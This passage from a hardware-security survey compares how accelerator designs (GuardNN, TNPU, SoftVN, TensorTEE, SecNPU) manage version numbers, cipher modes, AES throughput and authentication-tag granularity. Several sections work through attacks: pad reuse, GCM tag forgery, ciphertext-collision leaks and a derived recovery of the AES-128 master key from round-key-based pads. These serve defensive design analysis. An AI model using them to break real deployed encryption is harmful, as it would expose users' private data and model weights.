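On a processor, secrecy depends on integrity. An enclave program is allowed to output data in plaintext, so an attacker who can alter the program may be able to make it output a secret. GuardNN has no instruction that outputs data in plaintext. Everything that leaves the chip is encrypted, even if the host reorders or repeats instructions or corrupts the memory. A user who wants only privacy can therefore switch off the authentication tags and the hashing, but then has no assurance that the answer is correct.

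Without tags, a host can flip chosen bits of an encrypted input unnoticed. A host that can see how the user reacts to the result may then learn something about the input by changing it slightly and watching the reaction. Encryption without tags therefore suits users who keep their results to themselves.

GuardNN also assumes that one user owns both the model and the input. If a company supplied the weights and a customer held the session key, the customer and the host could work together to run a single layer on chosen inputs and read the weights from the results.

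A reviewer should also check the counters' starting values. The chip adds one to the feature count after each Forward, so the first layer's output has count 0. If the imported input also has count 0, a hostile host can send that output to the input's address and make the chip use the same pad twice. Starting the output counts at 1 prevents this. The host can also place features where weights used to be, so the version number needs a bit to distinguish features from weights.

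If a read uses an old version number and memory returns the old data that matches it, the data would pass the tag check even with integrity protection on, so the user also has to check the signed sequence of instructions.

Hua and colleagues timed the instructions on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. The key exchange took 23.1 ms, and importing the weights took from 2.2 ms for GoogleNet to 43.3 ms for VGG. For each image, SetInput took 0.1 ms, ExportOutput 0.01 ms and SignOutput 4.8 ms. These times are negligible for slow networks, as they say, but signing could noticeably slow fast ones. Their fastest 8-bit configuration ran GoogleNet at 93.7 images per second, or 10.7 ms each, and signing every result would add about 45% to that time unless the chip signed results in batches or in parallel with other work. The prototype encrypted memory but did not verify it, and its FPGA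 could not prove to a remote user which circuit it was running.

### TNPU's table in a processor enclave

In TNPU, the processor and the NPU share a chip and its DRAM, as in many phones. The user already trusts the enclave application that drives the NPU, so Lee and colleagues have that application keep the version numbers too.

The version numbers are in a table indexed by tensor and tile. Before a move-out, the application increments the tile's number and passes it to the NPU with the instruction. The hardware includes the number in the tag of every 64-byte block in the tile. For a move-in, the application looks up the tile's number and the hardware checks every block against it. The compiler or a library can add the code for this, since it already has the order of the transfers.

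TNPU encrypts tensors with AES-XTS, which needs no version number, so a mistake in the version-number table cannot make the chip reuse a pad. It can still make the chip accept old data or reject good data.

Between layers, the table holds one version number for each tensor. One number is not enough while a layer is running, because the NPU may have written some output tiles more often than others. An expand operation therefore replaces the tensor's entry with one entry per tile, and a merge operation combines them back into a single entry when the layer is done.

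Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix multiplication, C = A × B, in which each matrix has 4 × 4 elements cut into four tiles. Every output tile is the sum of two products. The top left tile, for example, is

C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁

The NPU writes the tile to memory after each product:

| Step | Operation | C₁₁ | C₁₂ | C₂₁ | C₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Expand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Add A₁₁B₁₁ to C₁₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
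| 2 | Add A₁₂B₂₁ to C₁₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Add A₁₁B₁₂ to C₁₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Add A₁₂B₂₂ to C₁₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Add A₂₁B₁₁ to C₂₁ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Add A₂₂B₂₁ to C₂₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Add A₂₁B₁₂ to C₂₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | Add A₂₂B₂₂ to C₂₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | Merge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In step 2, the NPU reads the unfinished C₁₁ using version number 1. A and B need only one version number each because the NPU does not write to them. After the merge, the table stores one version number, 2, for the whole of C, and the next layer uses that number to read C. The next time the NPU writes C, expand starts all four tiles at 2, so the numbers keep increasing and TNPU needs no separate count of inputs.

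Merging works only if every tile has the same version number, as in matrix multiplication. A well-designed library would compare the entries before discarding them. If one tile had received fewer writes than the rest, a merged number of 2 would make the chip reject that tile on the next read.

Lee and colleagues found that the table would take 0.14 KB on average with one version number per tensor. Adding the tile numbers raises the average to 1.3 KB. With tile numbers included, a transformer with 75.6 MB of data, the most memory-intensive of their 14 workloads, needs 7.5 KB. It would need about 8.3 MB with a 7-byte version number for every 64 bytes, as in Intel's engine.

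The table is stored in DRAM, so it needs protection from replay. TNPU therefore keeps a conventional integrity tree, but only for a fixed 128 MB region that holds the table, the enclave's code and private data, and a record of who owns each page of memory. The tensors are stored outside this region, in memory protected by encryption and tags but not by a tree. The tags are stored in their own region.

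The page record prevents the operating system, which controls the page tables, from mapping an NPU's memory into another program. Both the processor and the NPU check the record before accepting a new address translation. The NPU's driver also runs in an enclave, and the operating system can only send it requests.

The application sometimes has to write tensors itself, for instance when it prepares an input. The processor's caches have nowhere to store a version number, so TNPU adds instructions that carry the number and bypass the caches, moving 64 bytes at a time.

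A TNPU user has to trust the application, the driver and whatever compiler added the version code, as well as the chip. Attestation shows which application and driver are running but not that their code is correct, and the hardware uses any version number the application gives it.

### Checking the software's numbers

*SoftVN* (Umar, Hua and colleagues, 2022) applies software-provided version numbers to ordinary processors rather than accelerators, and it shows how hardware can catch some of the software's mistakes.

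Suppose a program adds array y to array x, and the current version numbers are 4 for x and 9 for y. Before the loop, the program enters each array's address range and version number in a 16-entry table in the processor core. Ordinary load instructions then take their version numbers from the table. For writes, the hardware adds one to the version number used for reads, so it writes x with version number 5. After the loop, the program records 5 as the new version number for x.

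A processor cache can evict a line that the program has only partly updated. The processor would then encrypt that line several times under the same version number. SoftVN prevents this with a buffer of four 64-byte slots, which holds each line until the program moves on to the next. An accelerator that writes finished tiles from a software-managed buffer does not have this problem.

SoftVN keeps each line's version number in DRAM, along with the integrity tree. Reads no longer wait for the stored numbers, and the hardware updates them in the background after writes. Before encrypting a write, the processor checks that the new number is greater than the stored one and raises an exception if it is not, so a bug in the program cannot cause pad reuse.

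The protection for reads is weaker. Umar and colleagues identify one case that the hardware does not detect, in which the program mistakenly supplies an old version number while an attacker restores the matching data.

Each of 28 neural network routines needed about six lines of software changes, and none used more than six of the 16 table entries. In simulations of 12 programs, the average overhead fell from 42% to 6%. A designer who adopts SoftVN's check gives up one advantage of MGX and TNPU, because the stored version numbers take up memory and need a tree.

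### Sharing tensors between two chips

A data-centre accelerator usually has its own DRAM and exchanges tensors with the host over a bus. In ZeRO-Offload, a method of training large language models, the accelerator constantly computes gradients and sends them to the host processor, which updates the weights and sends them back.

If the processor keeps a version number for every 64 bytes and the accelerator keeps one per tensor, neither can use the other's encrypted data directly. The sender has to decrypt each tensor and re-encrypt it for the transfer, and the receiver has to do the same on arrival. In a simulated training run of a GPT-2 model, transfers took 12% of the time without protection and 53% with an Intel-style engine on the processor and MGX on the accelerator.

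Han, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *TensorTEE*, removed this mismatch by giving the processor tensor-level version numbers too. The accelerator generates its numbers on the chip, much as MGX does. The processor is harder, because its instructions load and store individual words and do not identify tensors. A circuit in the memory controller has to detect them from the addresses:

- When the circuit sees four regularly spaced addresses with the same version number, it creates an entry in a 512-entry table on the chip.
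- When a read falls just past the end of an entry, the circuit assumes the same number applies and checks it against the one in DRAM. If they agree, it extends the entry.
- When a read falls inside an entry, the circuit uses the number from the table and skips both DRAM and the tree.

For writes, the circuit keeps one bit per line and flips it when the processor updates the line. It raises the tensor's version number after every line has been updated exactly once. If the program updates a line twice or skips one, the circuit deletes the entry and uses the version numbers in DRAM, which are always up to date. A wrong guess about where a tensor begins or ends takes extra time but does not weaken the protection.

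Han and colleagues chose detection over SoftVN's declarations because training software splits and merges tensors as it runs, which makes them hard to track in source code. SoftVN also has a separate table in each core, so a tensor that eight cores share needs eight entries. Detection takes time to settle, but during the weight updates, 80% of accesses fell inside a known tensor by the fifth iteration and 95% by the twentieth, which is quick for training runs that last thousands of iterations. The benefit shrinks if a program uses more than 512 tensors.

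To transfer a tensor, the two chips first attest to each other and agree on a shared memory key. The sender passes the tensor's address, version number and tag through an encrypted channel, while the ciphertext travels directly from one DRAM to the other. The receiver can decrypt the ciphertext without converting it first. In simulation, training ran 4.0 times as fast as with the mismatched pair of schemes, and 2.1% slower than with no protection.

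Because the processor and the accelerator share a key, each pad must be unique across both memories. If each chip writes different data to its own address 4096 under version number 7, both use the same pad. A designer can prevent this by giving the two memories separate address ranges or including a chip identifier in the cipher input.

### SecNPU and independence from the processor

*SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the processor only to set up a run, after which the accelerator would handle all of its own memory protection. The design is for large language models on an accelerator with separate memory.

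Compilers often rearrange a model's data to suit the accelerator. A block that the processor has encrypted will then not decrypt correctly at its new address. SecNPU keeps a small table on the accelerator that records the new order of the blocks, the block size and the address where the data began in the processor's memory. Suppose six blocks of 1 MB, A to F, arrive in the order A, E, C, B, F, D. The table stores this order as 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 4. When the accelerator reads the fourth block, the table shows that it was originally block 2, so the accelerator decrypts it using block 2's old address.

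The paper's worked example contains a small error. It adds 2 MB to the starting address to find block 2. If block 1 is at the start, block 2 is only 1 MB further on. Adding 2 MB then gives the address of block 3, so hardware built this way would reject good data.

The processor also prepares the tags at start-up. The accelerator receives them while it processes the user's prompt, when it has memory bandwidth to spare, and verifies the data afterwards. The model's first output token is therefore computed from data the accelerator has not yet verified. A system should wait for verification before acting on that token.

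It is less clear how SecNPU protects the version numbers. The accelerator has a 32 KB counter cache, which suggests that some counters spill into DRAM. The paper describes neither a tree to protect them nor a rule for deriving them from the schedule. Without one of these, an attacker could replay an old counter along with its data. The paper would need to explain how it prevents this to show that the accelerator can protect itself.

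Peng and colleagues simulated language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. They report that SecNPU ran inference 1.51 times as fast as a design based on TNPU and 1.22 times as fast as one based on TensorTEE, and added 13.3% overhead compared with no protection. Secure start-up was 1.61 times as fast as in the TensorTEE-like design. SecNPU's additions increased the chip's area by 1.63% and its power by 6.6%.

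The comparisons probably overstate SecNPU's gains over TNPU and TensorTEE as published. The TNPU-like rival sends every check from the accelerator to a separate processor, whereas TNPU puts the two on one chip. The TensorTEE-like rival sends integrity checks to the processor, but Han and colleagues describe an accelerator that verifies its own tensors.

### Choosing a keeper

GuardNN requires the least trust from the user, so it suits an accelerator in someone else's server. TNPU's table is a reasonable choice when the application already runs in an enclave on the same chip, since the user trusts that application anyway. TensorTEE's extra hardware is justified if a processor and an accelerator repeatedly update the same tensors.

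For GuardNN, the malicious host in the table is the whole processor and its software. For the other designs, it is the operating system and any other privileged software, because the user trusts the processor itself. In all five designs, the host can refuse to run the job.

| Design | Keeper of the version numbers | What the user trusts | Storage for the numbers | What else a malicious host can do |
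|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | Chip for writes, host for reads | Accelerator and its manufacturer | A few counters on the chip | Spoil the results, which the user can detect only with integrity protection on |
| TNPU | Application in a processor enclave | Processor, NPU, application and driver | 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB at most, in a 128 MB region with a tree | Exploit errors in the application's table by restoring old data |
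| SoftVN | Enclave program for reads, processor for writes | Processor and enclave program | 16 entries per core, plus a number per line in DRAM with a tree | Restore old data if the program supplies a matching old number |
| TensorTEE | Processor's memory controller and the accelerator | Both chips and the enclave program | 512-entry table on the processor, plus a number per line in its DRAM with a tree; on-chip state on the accelerator | Disrupt transfers between the chips |
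| SecNPU | Accelerator, after the processor has set up the run | Both chips and the start-up software | 32 KB counter cache, with no stated protection for counters outside it | Disrupt transfers, and possibly replay counters that have left the cache |

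## Choosing the cipher mode and producing enough pads

The damage from a repeated version number depends on the cipher mode, which is the way a design applies AES to data longer than one 16-byte block. MGX and GuardNN use counter mode with a separate tag. SecureLoop uses AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a built-in tag. TNPU uses AES-XTS, which sends the data itself through the cipher.

In every mode the chip needs enough AES hardware to keep up with memory, and each AES call produces only 16 bytes. Two recent designs use much less hardware by stretching one AES result over a whole block, but the published method can expose the key.

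### What a repeated pad exposes

Take four-bit data and the pad 0110. The chip writes 0000 to an address and later writes 1011 there under the same version number, so it uses the same pad twice:

0000 ⊕ 0110 = 0110

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two data values, 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Because the first data value was zero, this result is the second value, and the first ciphertext is the pad.

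Zero is a good guess for a value in a neural network because many networks apply a function called ReLU to each layer's output, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a correct guess reveals a pad, it exposes only the data encrypted with that pad, since the pads for other addresses and version numbers remain secret.

AES-GCM encrypts in the same way, so it has the same weakness. Its name for the value that must never repeat is the nonce. In SecureLoop, Lee and colleagues build this value from the version number, the address and a random starting value. A repeated nonce also endangers the tags. For one 16-byte block of ciphertext C, the tag is

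T = (C · H²) ⊕ (ℓ · H) ⊕ M

The dots mean multiplication in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements, where addition is XOR. H is a secret that depends only on the key, ℓ encodes the length of the data, and M is a mask that AES computes from the nonce. Without the mask, an attacker could solve for H.

If two blocks of equal length have the same nonce, they also have the same mask, and it cancels:

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂) · H²

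The attacker knows everything here except H. Dividing gives H², which has exactly one square root in this field, so the attacker can compute H. For a 64-byte block, the equation has degree five, so there are at most five candidates for H to try. Shortened tags reveal less per repeat, so the attacker needs more repeats.

H is the same for all memory under that key. The attacker can now take any 16-byte block, change its ciphertext from C to C′, and correct the tag:

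T′ = T ⊕ (C ⊕ C′) · H²

The new tag passes, so one repeat at one address removes integrity protection from every address. If the tag is instead built from an ordinary keyed hash, such as the HMAC in TNPU, a repeated version number lets an attacker replay the block concerned but does not reveal the tag key. A designer who picks GCM therefore has to be especially sure that resets and other events cannot make version numbers repeat.

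### What XTS reveals

XTS computes

C = AES_K(P ⊕ t) ⊕ t

where t, the tweak, is a secret value derived from the address. Equal data at different addresses gives different ciphertext. In TNPU the version number goes into the tag but not into the tweak, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same ciphertext both times. *YAVIN* (2026) notes that XTS by itself provides no integrity, freshness or replay protection either, which is why TNPU needs its tags.

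*Zebrafix* (2025) explains that an observer of this kind of encryption can tell whether a write changed the data in a 16-byte block, because the ciphertext changes only if the data does. *CipherGuard* (2025) describes two attacks on AMD processors that use the same construction. In a collision attack, the observer looks for repeated ciphertexts. If a program swaps two different values when a secret bit is 1 and leaves them alone when it is 0, the observer can tell from the ciphertext which happened. In a dictionary attack, the observer builds a list of known data and the matching ciphertexts for one address, then looks up later ciphertexts in it.

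An accelerator makes these comparisons easy because it writes the same layer's output to the same addresses for every input. If an attacker records one 16-byte block of a feature map over many inputs, the most common ciphertext probably represents all zeros. Doing this for every block gives the attacker a rough map of where the features are zero for each new input. The NPUs in the TNPU simulations use two-byte values, so each block holds eight. How much of a private image this map would expose depends on the network and would need measuring.

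*TEE Anchor* (2026) names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of two processor attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. AMD counters software attacks that exploit this property with a feature that *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) calls ciphertext hiding, in which the memory controller stops showing a virtual machine's ciphertext to anyone else. This does not stop a device on the memory bus, which reads the ciphertext after it has left the controller.

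Processor makers accepted the leak because, as *Obelix* (2025) explains, keeping a fresh number for every write does not scale to gigabytes of memory. TNPU already has a version number for every transfer, so a designer could add it to the tweak. Equal data would then encrypt to different ciphertext on each write. If a software bug repeated a number, the attacker would learn only whether the block had changed, whereas in counter mode the attacker would get the XOR of the old and new data.

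XTS decryption also can't start until the data arrives. Lee and colleagues simulate XTS with a delay of 13 cycles, and counter mode with 10 cycles to make a pad and one to apply it. The pad is ready well within the 100-cycle DRAM delay, so counter mode adds only the one cycle needed to apply it.

Naskar (2026) proposes *Tessera*, an engine for decrypting model weights on edge devices, and calculates that direct decryption would cut bandwidth to 72% of the maximum on one NVIDIA board. The calculation adds 16.8 ns of AES to every 43.2 ns memory fetch, which would be right only if each fetch had to wait for the previous block to be decrypted. A pipelined engine decrypts one block while the next is arriving, so the delay occurs only about once in a long tile. Latency is therefore a weak argument against XTS when tiles are large. Chip area is a stronger argument, because XTS needs hardware for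 both AES encryption and decryption, while counter mode uses only AES encryption.

| Mode | Version number in the encryption | What leaks or fails | Tag included | AES work on a read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter mode | Yes | A repeat reveals the XOR of two data values | No | Can finish before the data arrive |
| AES-GCM | Yes | A repeat does the same and lets the attacker forge tags throughout memory | Yes | Pad can finish early, but the tag check needs the data |
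| AES-XTS, as in TNPU | No | Equal data at one address is always visible | No | Starts when the data arrive |

Counter mode is a sound default for a chip that generates its own version numbers for writes. Where software supplies the numbers, XTS with the version number in its tweak is a better choice because mistakes in the numbers do less harm.

### How many AES engines a chip needs

All off-chip data has to pass through the AES engines, so SecureLoop (Lee et al.) sets the usable memory bandwidth to the lower of the DRAM's rate and the engines' rate. It compares three published AES designs. A pipelined engine has separate hardware for each round of the cipher and can accept a new block every cycle. A parallel engine processes a whole block at once but reuses the same hardware for successive rounds. A serial engine works on a small piece of the block at a time.

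| AES engine | Cycles per 16 bytes | Gates | Energy per 16 bytes | Engines needed for 16 bytes per cycle | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165.1 pJ | 1 | 78,800 |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 194.6 pJ | 11 | 101,200 |
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 pJ | 336 | 1,008,000 |

The last two columns are derived from the others. The smallest engine needs by far the most gates to reach a high rate. Xuan and colleagues (2026) use the same figures and prefer the parallel engine for its balance of speed and area. That choice is right only up to eight parallel engines, which together handle 11.6 bytes per cycle in 73,600 gates. Beyond that, one pipelined engine is smaller and faster.

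GCM also needs a multiplier for the tags, which takes 60,100 gates in the pipelined version, 9,700 in the parallel version and 3,300 in the serial version. Three pipelined GCM engines, one each for inputs, weights and outputs, total 416,700 gates. Lee and colleagues estimate this at about 35% of the logic in Eyeriss, a low-power research accelerator. In their simulations, 30 serial GCM engines performed about as well as one parallel engine but took ten times the area.

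A slow engine also wastes other hardware. With a parallel GCM engine, adding arithmetic units brought little benefit because decrypted data did not arrive fast enough. Doubling the DRAM bandwidth did not make the image classifier AlexNet run faster. Some of the best designs for their area had a small on-chip buffer and used the space for a pipelined engine.

On a large chip the cost is much easier to absorb. In GuardNN, Hua and colleagues estimate what Google's first TPU would need. It runs at 700 MHz and has a peak memory bandwidth of 272 gigabits per second. They start from a small published engine that encrypts 991 megabits per second at 875 MHz. An engine does a fixed amount of work per cycle, so at the TPU's slower clock it would manage

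991 × 700 / 875 ≈ 793 megabits per second

Dividing 272,000 by 793 gives just over 343, so the chip needs 344 engines. Without the clock scaling, the count would be 275, a fifth too few. Each engine occupies 0.0031 mm² and draws 3.85 mW, so all 344 take up 0.3% of the TPU's area and use 1.8% of its power.

Four pipelined engines would also be enough. Each produces 128 bits per cycle, or 89.6 gigabits per second at 700 MHz, so three would fall just short of the 272 gigabits per second needed. Both counts allow one AES call for every 16 bytes, which is enough for the pads. If the tags also use AES, the chip may need about twice as many engines.

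The same protection requires much more hardware on an FPGA. GuardNN's prototype runs at 200 MHz and needs three AES engines to match the accelerator's memory traffic. Each engine adds 8.2% to the number of lookup tables, which make up most of the FPGA's logic. A fourth engine would cut the worst slowdown from 3.1% to 1.9%.

For a current edge device, Naskar projects that one pipelined engine at 1.4 GHz, or two at 700 MHz, could keep up with 22.4 GB per second. The estimate of 100,000 gates covers a single pipeline, so the two-engine design would need about 200,000.

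Data-centre chips need far more AES throughput. NVIDIA's H100 moves about 3,000 GB per second to and from memory, or 187.5 billion AES blocks per second. At an assumed 1.5 GHz, that takes 125 pipelined engines totalling nearly 10 million gates, still a small part of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using the GPU's existing arithmetic units instead and gives an order-of-magnitude estimate that AES-GCM would take 11% of their capacity. The estimate is probably too low, because it is based on the chip's peak rate for matrix arithmetic, while AES consists mostly of table lookups and XORs.

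### Sharing one pad across a block

A 64-byte block needs four pads. Using one pad for all four 16-byte segments cuts the AES work by three quarters, but *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to break this scheme with a Single-Element Collision Attack.

Here is a small version with four-bit segments and the shared pad 0110:

| Segment | Data | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 0110 |
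| 2 | 1011 | 1101 |
| 3 | 0000 | 0110 |
| 4 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 5 | 0000 | 0110 |
| 6 | 1110 | 1000 |

The attacker sees only the last column. The value 0110 appears three times, so the attacker guesses that it stands for zero, the most common data value. XORing 0110 with 0000 gives the pad, which decrypts the other three segments. The attack works because the chip reuses the pad within a single write, even though the version number never repeats between writes.

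With real 16-byte segments, this version of the attack needs several segments that are entirely zero. An attacker can avoid that requirement by treating each byte position separately, because bytes at the same position in different segments are encrypted with the same pad byte. A 512-byte block has 32 segments, so the attacker gets 32 samples for each pad byte. If half the one-byte values are zero, the most common ciphertext byte in each position is almost certainly the pad byte.

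This mistake is easy to make in a specification. Naskar proves that a fixed counter leaks sparse tensors, and so derives the counter from the address. But the formula gives each 64-byte line only one counter value, and the algorithm shows one AES call producing the whole 64-byte pad, when an AES call produces only 16 bytes. If the hardware repeats those 16 bytes four times, all four blocks in the line share a pad. If it counts up from the line's value, as counter mode normally does, the second block of line 7 uses counter value 8 and gets the same pad as the first block of line 8. Numbering 16-byte blocks instead of lines fixes both problems, although a 32-bit number then covers 64 GiB instead of 256 GiB. GuardNN already does this by including the address of each 16-byte block in the counter.

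### Pads made from round keys

SeDA's remedy keeps the single AES call and changes its result slightly for each segment. AES begins by expanding its key into a series of 128-bit round keys, one for each stage of the cipher. For AES-128 there are eleven, counting the original key as round key 0. SeDA XORs the shared pad S with a different round key for each segment:

padᵢ = S ⊕ kᵢ

The round keys already exist inside the engine, so the only extra hardware is a few XOR gates. In simulations, area and power stay almost constant as the required bandwidth rises, whereas with whole AES engines added instead, they grow in proportion to the bandwidth.

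Every pad in the block is now different, and the attack on repeated ciphertexts fails. But the pads are related. XOR any two of them and the shared part disappears:

padᵢ ⊕ padⱼ = kᵢ ⊕ kⱼ

The address and version number affect only S, so they disappear too, and the difference depends only on the key and the choice of round keys. An attacker who knows the data in two segments of one block can compute this difference from the ciphertext. The known data could be zeros, the attacker's own input, or weights copied unchanged from a public model.

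The same difference applies to every block in memory that uses the same round keys in the same positions, so the attacker can remove it from each block, which turns the scheme back into a shared pad. For AES-128 the result is worse, because the difference between neighbouring round keys is enough to calculate the master key. Neither paper discusses this attack, which this report derives from the algorithm as published.

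Write a round key as four 32-bit words, a, b, c and d. AES-128 computes the next round key from it as follows:

a′ = a ⊕ g(d), b′ = b ⊕ a′, c′ = c ⊕ b′, d′ = d ⊕ c′

The function g rotates the word by one byte, replaces each byte using a public table and XORs in a public constant. Anyone can reverse it. The difference between the two round keys has four words:

D₁ = a ⊕ a′ = g(d), D₂ = b ⊕ b′ = a′, D₃ = c ⊕ c′ = b′, D₄ = d ⊕ d′ = c′

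The attacker can work out all four words of the earlier key from these. The table shows this calculation for the example key in the AES standard, assuming that two neighbouring segments of zeros use round keys 0 and 1. The second column is then the XOR of the two segments' ciphertexts.

| Word | Difference | Calculation | Recovered key word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8b84eb01 | D₁ ⊕ D₂ | 2b7e1516 |
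| 2 | a0fafe17 | D₂ ⊕ D₃ | 28aed2a6 |
| 3 | 88542cb1 | D₃ ⊕ D₄ | abf71588 |
| 4 | 23a33939 | Reverse g on D₁ | 09cf4f3c |

The last column is the master key, which the attacker found without searching. If the segments use later round keys, the same calculation gives one of those, and the attacker can run the expansion backwards to the master key because each AES-128 round key determines the one before it. To check a guess about the data, the attacker computes the block's pads from the candidate key, the address and the version number, which is easy to predict from a public schedule. Recovering an AES-256 key is harder because it takes two consecutive round keys, but the constant differences between pads still leak.

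A single expansion provides enough pads for only about 11 segments. For larger blocks, SeDA suggests expanding K ⊕ (a ‖ v) instead of K, where a is the address and v is the version number. The differences then vary from block to block, but the calculation above recovers K ⊕ (a ‖ v), and XORing that with (a ‖ v) gives K.

### Choosing combinations of round keys

In the 2026 design, Xuan and colleagues XOR the shared pad with combinations of round keys. They count ten round keys for AES-128, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the empty one. A function called RANDSELECT picks as many combinations as the block needs.

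The shared pad still cancels. Two pads now differ by the XOR of all the round keys that appear in one combination but not the other. If only one round key remains, the attacker can run the key expansion backwards from it. If two neighbouring round keys remain, the calculation in the table works. Of the 1,023 possible differences between two distinct combinations, 10 are single round keys and 9 are neighbouring pairs. If the combinations are chosen at random, about one known pair of segments in 54 exposes the key directly. An all-zero 64-byte block contains six pairs of segments, so an attacker might need about ten such blocks.

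How often the chip makes the random choice also matters, and the published algorithm does not specify how the chip reproduces that choice when it decrypts. If the chip chooses once and keeps the combinations, the differences between pads are the same in every block, as in SeDA. If it chooses afresh for each block, storing the choices brings back the per-block records that these designs try to avoid. The chip could instead compute each choice from the address and version number, but an attacker could do the same unless the function used a secret key, and a strong keyed function takes about as much computation as the AES calls the scheme was meant to save.

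The security argument given by Xuan and colleagues holds only for each pad on its own. They argue that AES output looks random to anyone without the key, and that XORing a random-looking value with a fixed unknown value gives another random-looking value. But the attacker sees several segments encrypted with pads that share the same S, and together those pads do not look random.

The paper also describes the round keys as statistically independent, but in AES-128 any one of them determines all the others. It dismisses known related-key attacks, partly because each pad includes the block's address and version number. Those attacks are irrelevant here, but the address and version number offer no protection once they cancel. Using the round keys only to make pads does not help either, because they come from the same key that produces S.

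Replacing the round keys with unrelated secret constants would protect the master key, but the differences between pads would still be constant, so known data in one block would still help decrypt the others. The segment number has to go into the cipher's input, as in Intel's engine, and each segment then needs its own AES call. On a chip the size of the TPU, the hardware for this takes up well under 1% of the area, so there is little reason to take the shortcut. The choice is harder for a small accelerator, but its designer can use fewer engines and accept slower execution, or give up some of the on-chip buffer to make room for a pipelined engine.

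## Choosing how much data each authentication tag covers

An accelerator that computes its own version numbers keeps only one kind of extra data in off-chip memory, the authentication tags. Their cost depends on the size of the authentication block. With 8-byte tags, the added storage and traffic are:

- 8 / 64 = 12.5% for 64-byte blocks
- 8 / 512 ≈ 1.6% for 512-byte blocks
- 8 / 1,024 ≈ 0.8% for 1 KB blocks

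For VGG16 with one-byte weights, 8-byte tags take up about 17 MB if each tag covers a 64-byte block, and about 2 MB if each covers a 512-byte block. Using full 16-byte AES-GCM tags doubles both figures.

In their 2026 paper, Xuan and colleagues simulated MGX with both block sizes on 13 networks. The larger blocks cut the average slowdown from 10.93% to 4.28% on a server accelerator, and from 10.95% to 2.90% on an edge accelerator. Both reduced slowdowns are still well above 1.6%. Larger blocks can also make the accelerator fetch data it doesn't need, because the chip must fetch all the data a tag covers to check the tag. In *SecureLoop*, Lee and colleagues call this extra data redundant reads.

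Naskar describes an extreme case from encryption, in which some chips decrypt memory only in whole pages of 4,096 bytes. Fetching 128 bytes of normalisation parameters then moves 32 times as much data as the accelerator needs, and fetching a 288-byte tile of weights moves about 14 times as much. Using one authentication tag per page would have the same effect.

### Two layers with different tiles

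For MGX, Hua and colleagues proposed one tag for each object the accelerator reads or writes at a time, in practice one tag per tile. This gives the fewest tags for a layer considered alone, but the next layer may divide the same data into different tiles.

For example, one layer might write a feature map of 48 × 48 one-byte values (2,304 bytes) as three tiles, each 48 rows by 16 columns, and the next layer might read it as four tiles of 24 × 24. The top left tile needs the first 24 columns, which lie in the first two written tiles. With one tag per written tile, the chip must fetch both in full, reading 1,536 bytes to use 576. The other three tiles also need two written tiles each, so the chip reads 6,144 bytes in total, 3,840 of them redundant.

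The table compares this with smaller blocks. It counts 8-byte tags both when the first layer writes them and when the next layer reads them. Without protection, the two layers would move 4,608 bytes.

| Block, rows × columns | Block size (bytes) | Redundant bytes | Tag bytes | Total extra bytes | Increase in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 16 (one written tile) | 768 | 3,840 | 88 | 3,928 | 85% |
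| 24 × 16 | 384 | 768 | 112 | 880 | 19% |
| 12 × 16 | 192 | 768 | 224 | 992 | 22% |
| 24 × 8 | 192 | 0 | 192 | 192 | 4% |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 0 | 576 | 576 | 12.5% |

A block's overhead depends on its shape as well as its size. The 12 × 16 and 24 × 8 blocks hold the same amount of data, but the 12 × 16 block has five times the overhead because it crosses the boundary at column 24.

The chip could also rehash the feature map between the layers by reading the finished map, checking the old tags, and writing the map back with new tags that suit the next layer. Here that adds 4,720 bytes, more than any row of the table. Rehashing makes more sense when the next layer reads its input several times, because without it the redundant reads recur on every pass. If the next layer read this map even twice, rehashing would add fewer bytes than keeping one tag per written tile.

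A rehash is another write, so it needs a new version number, which is easy to overlook because the data do not change. Under AES-GCM, if a new block starts at the same address as an old one and keeps the old version number, the nonce repeats, which can expose the secret used to compute every tag.

Convolution causes mismatches even within one layer. With a 3 × 3 filter moving one step at a time, an output tile 8 values wide needs 10 columns of input, so neighbouring input tiles share two columns, which Lee and colleagues call a halo. To keep one tag per tile, the chip would have to store the halo twice, with separate encryption and tags for each copy. If it stores one copy, it may have to fetch extra data around the halo. Accelerators that first convert convolution into matrix multiplication have no overlapping tiles, but the conversion duplicates the shared values.

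### Buffer space and waiting

A chip that must verify data before using it has to hold each block in a buffer until the tag matches. *SILK* compares several block sizes for language models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights. In the slowest of ten test tiles, 256-byte blocks added 6.1% to run time and 512-byte blocks added 4.4%. Blocks of 8 KiB or more added 3.1%, but each data stream needed a 32 KiB buffer, compared with 0.5 KiB for the 512-byte blocks.

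Large blocks suit weights, which the accelerator reads in order, but are poorly suited to small lookups. Language-model software often keeps the key-value cache in pages and records their locations in a table. The accelerator needs only 4 bytes from the table to find a page, but it cannot request the page until it has verified the whole block containing those bytes. In *SILK*'s model, these lookups added 6.07 percentage points to run time when each tag covered 8 KiB, and at most 0.52 points when each tag covered 256 or 512 bytes. A designer can give each kind of data its own block size because the chip can identify which kind it is reading.

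### How SecureLoop searches for a schedule

SecureLoop extends Timeloop, an existing tool that searches for a good schedule for each layer. It works in three steps.

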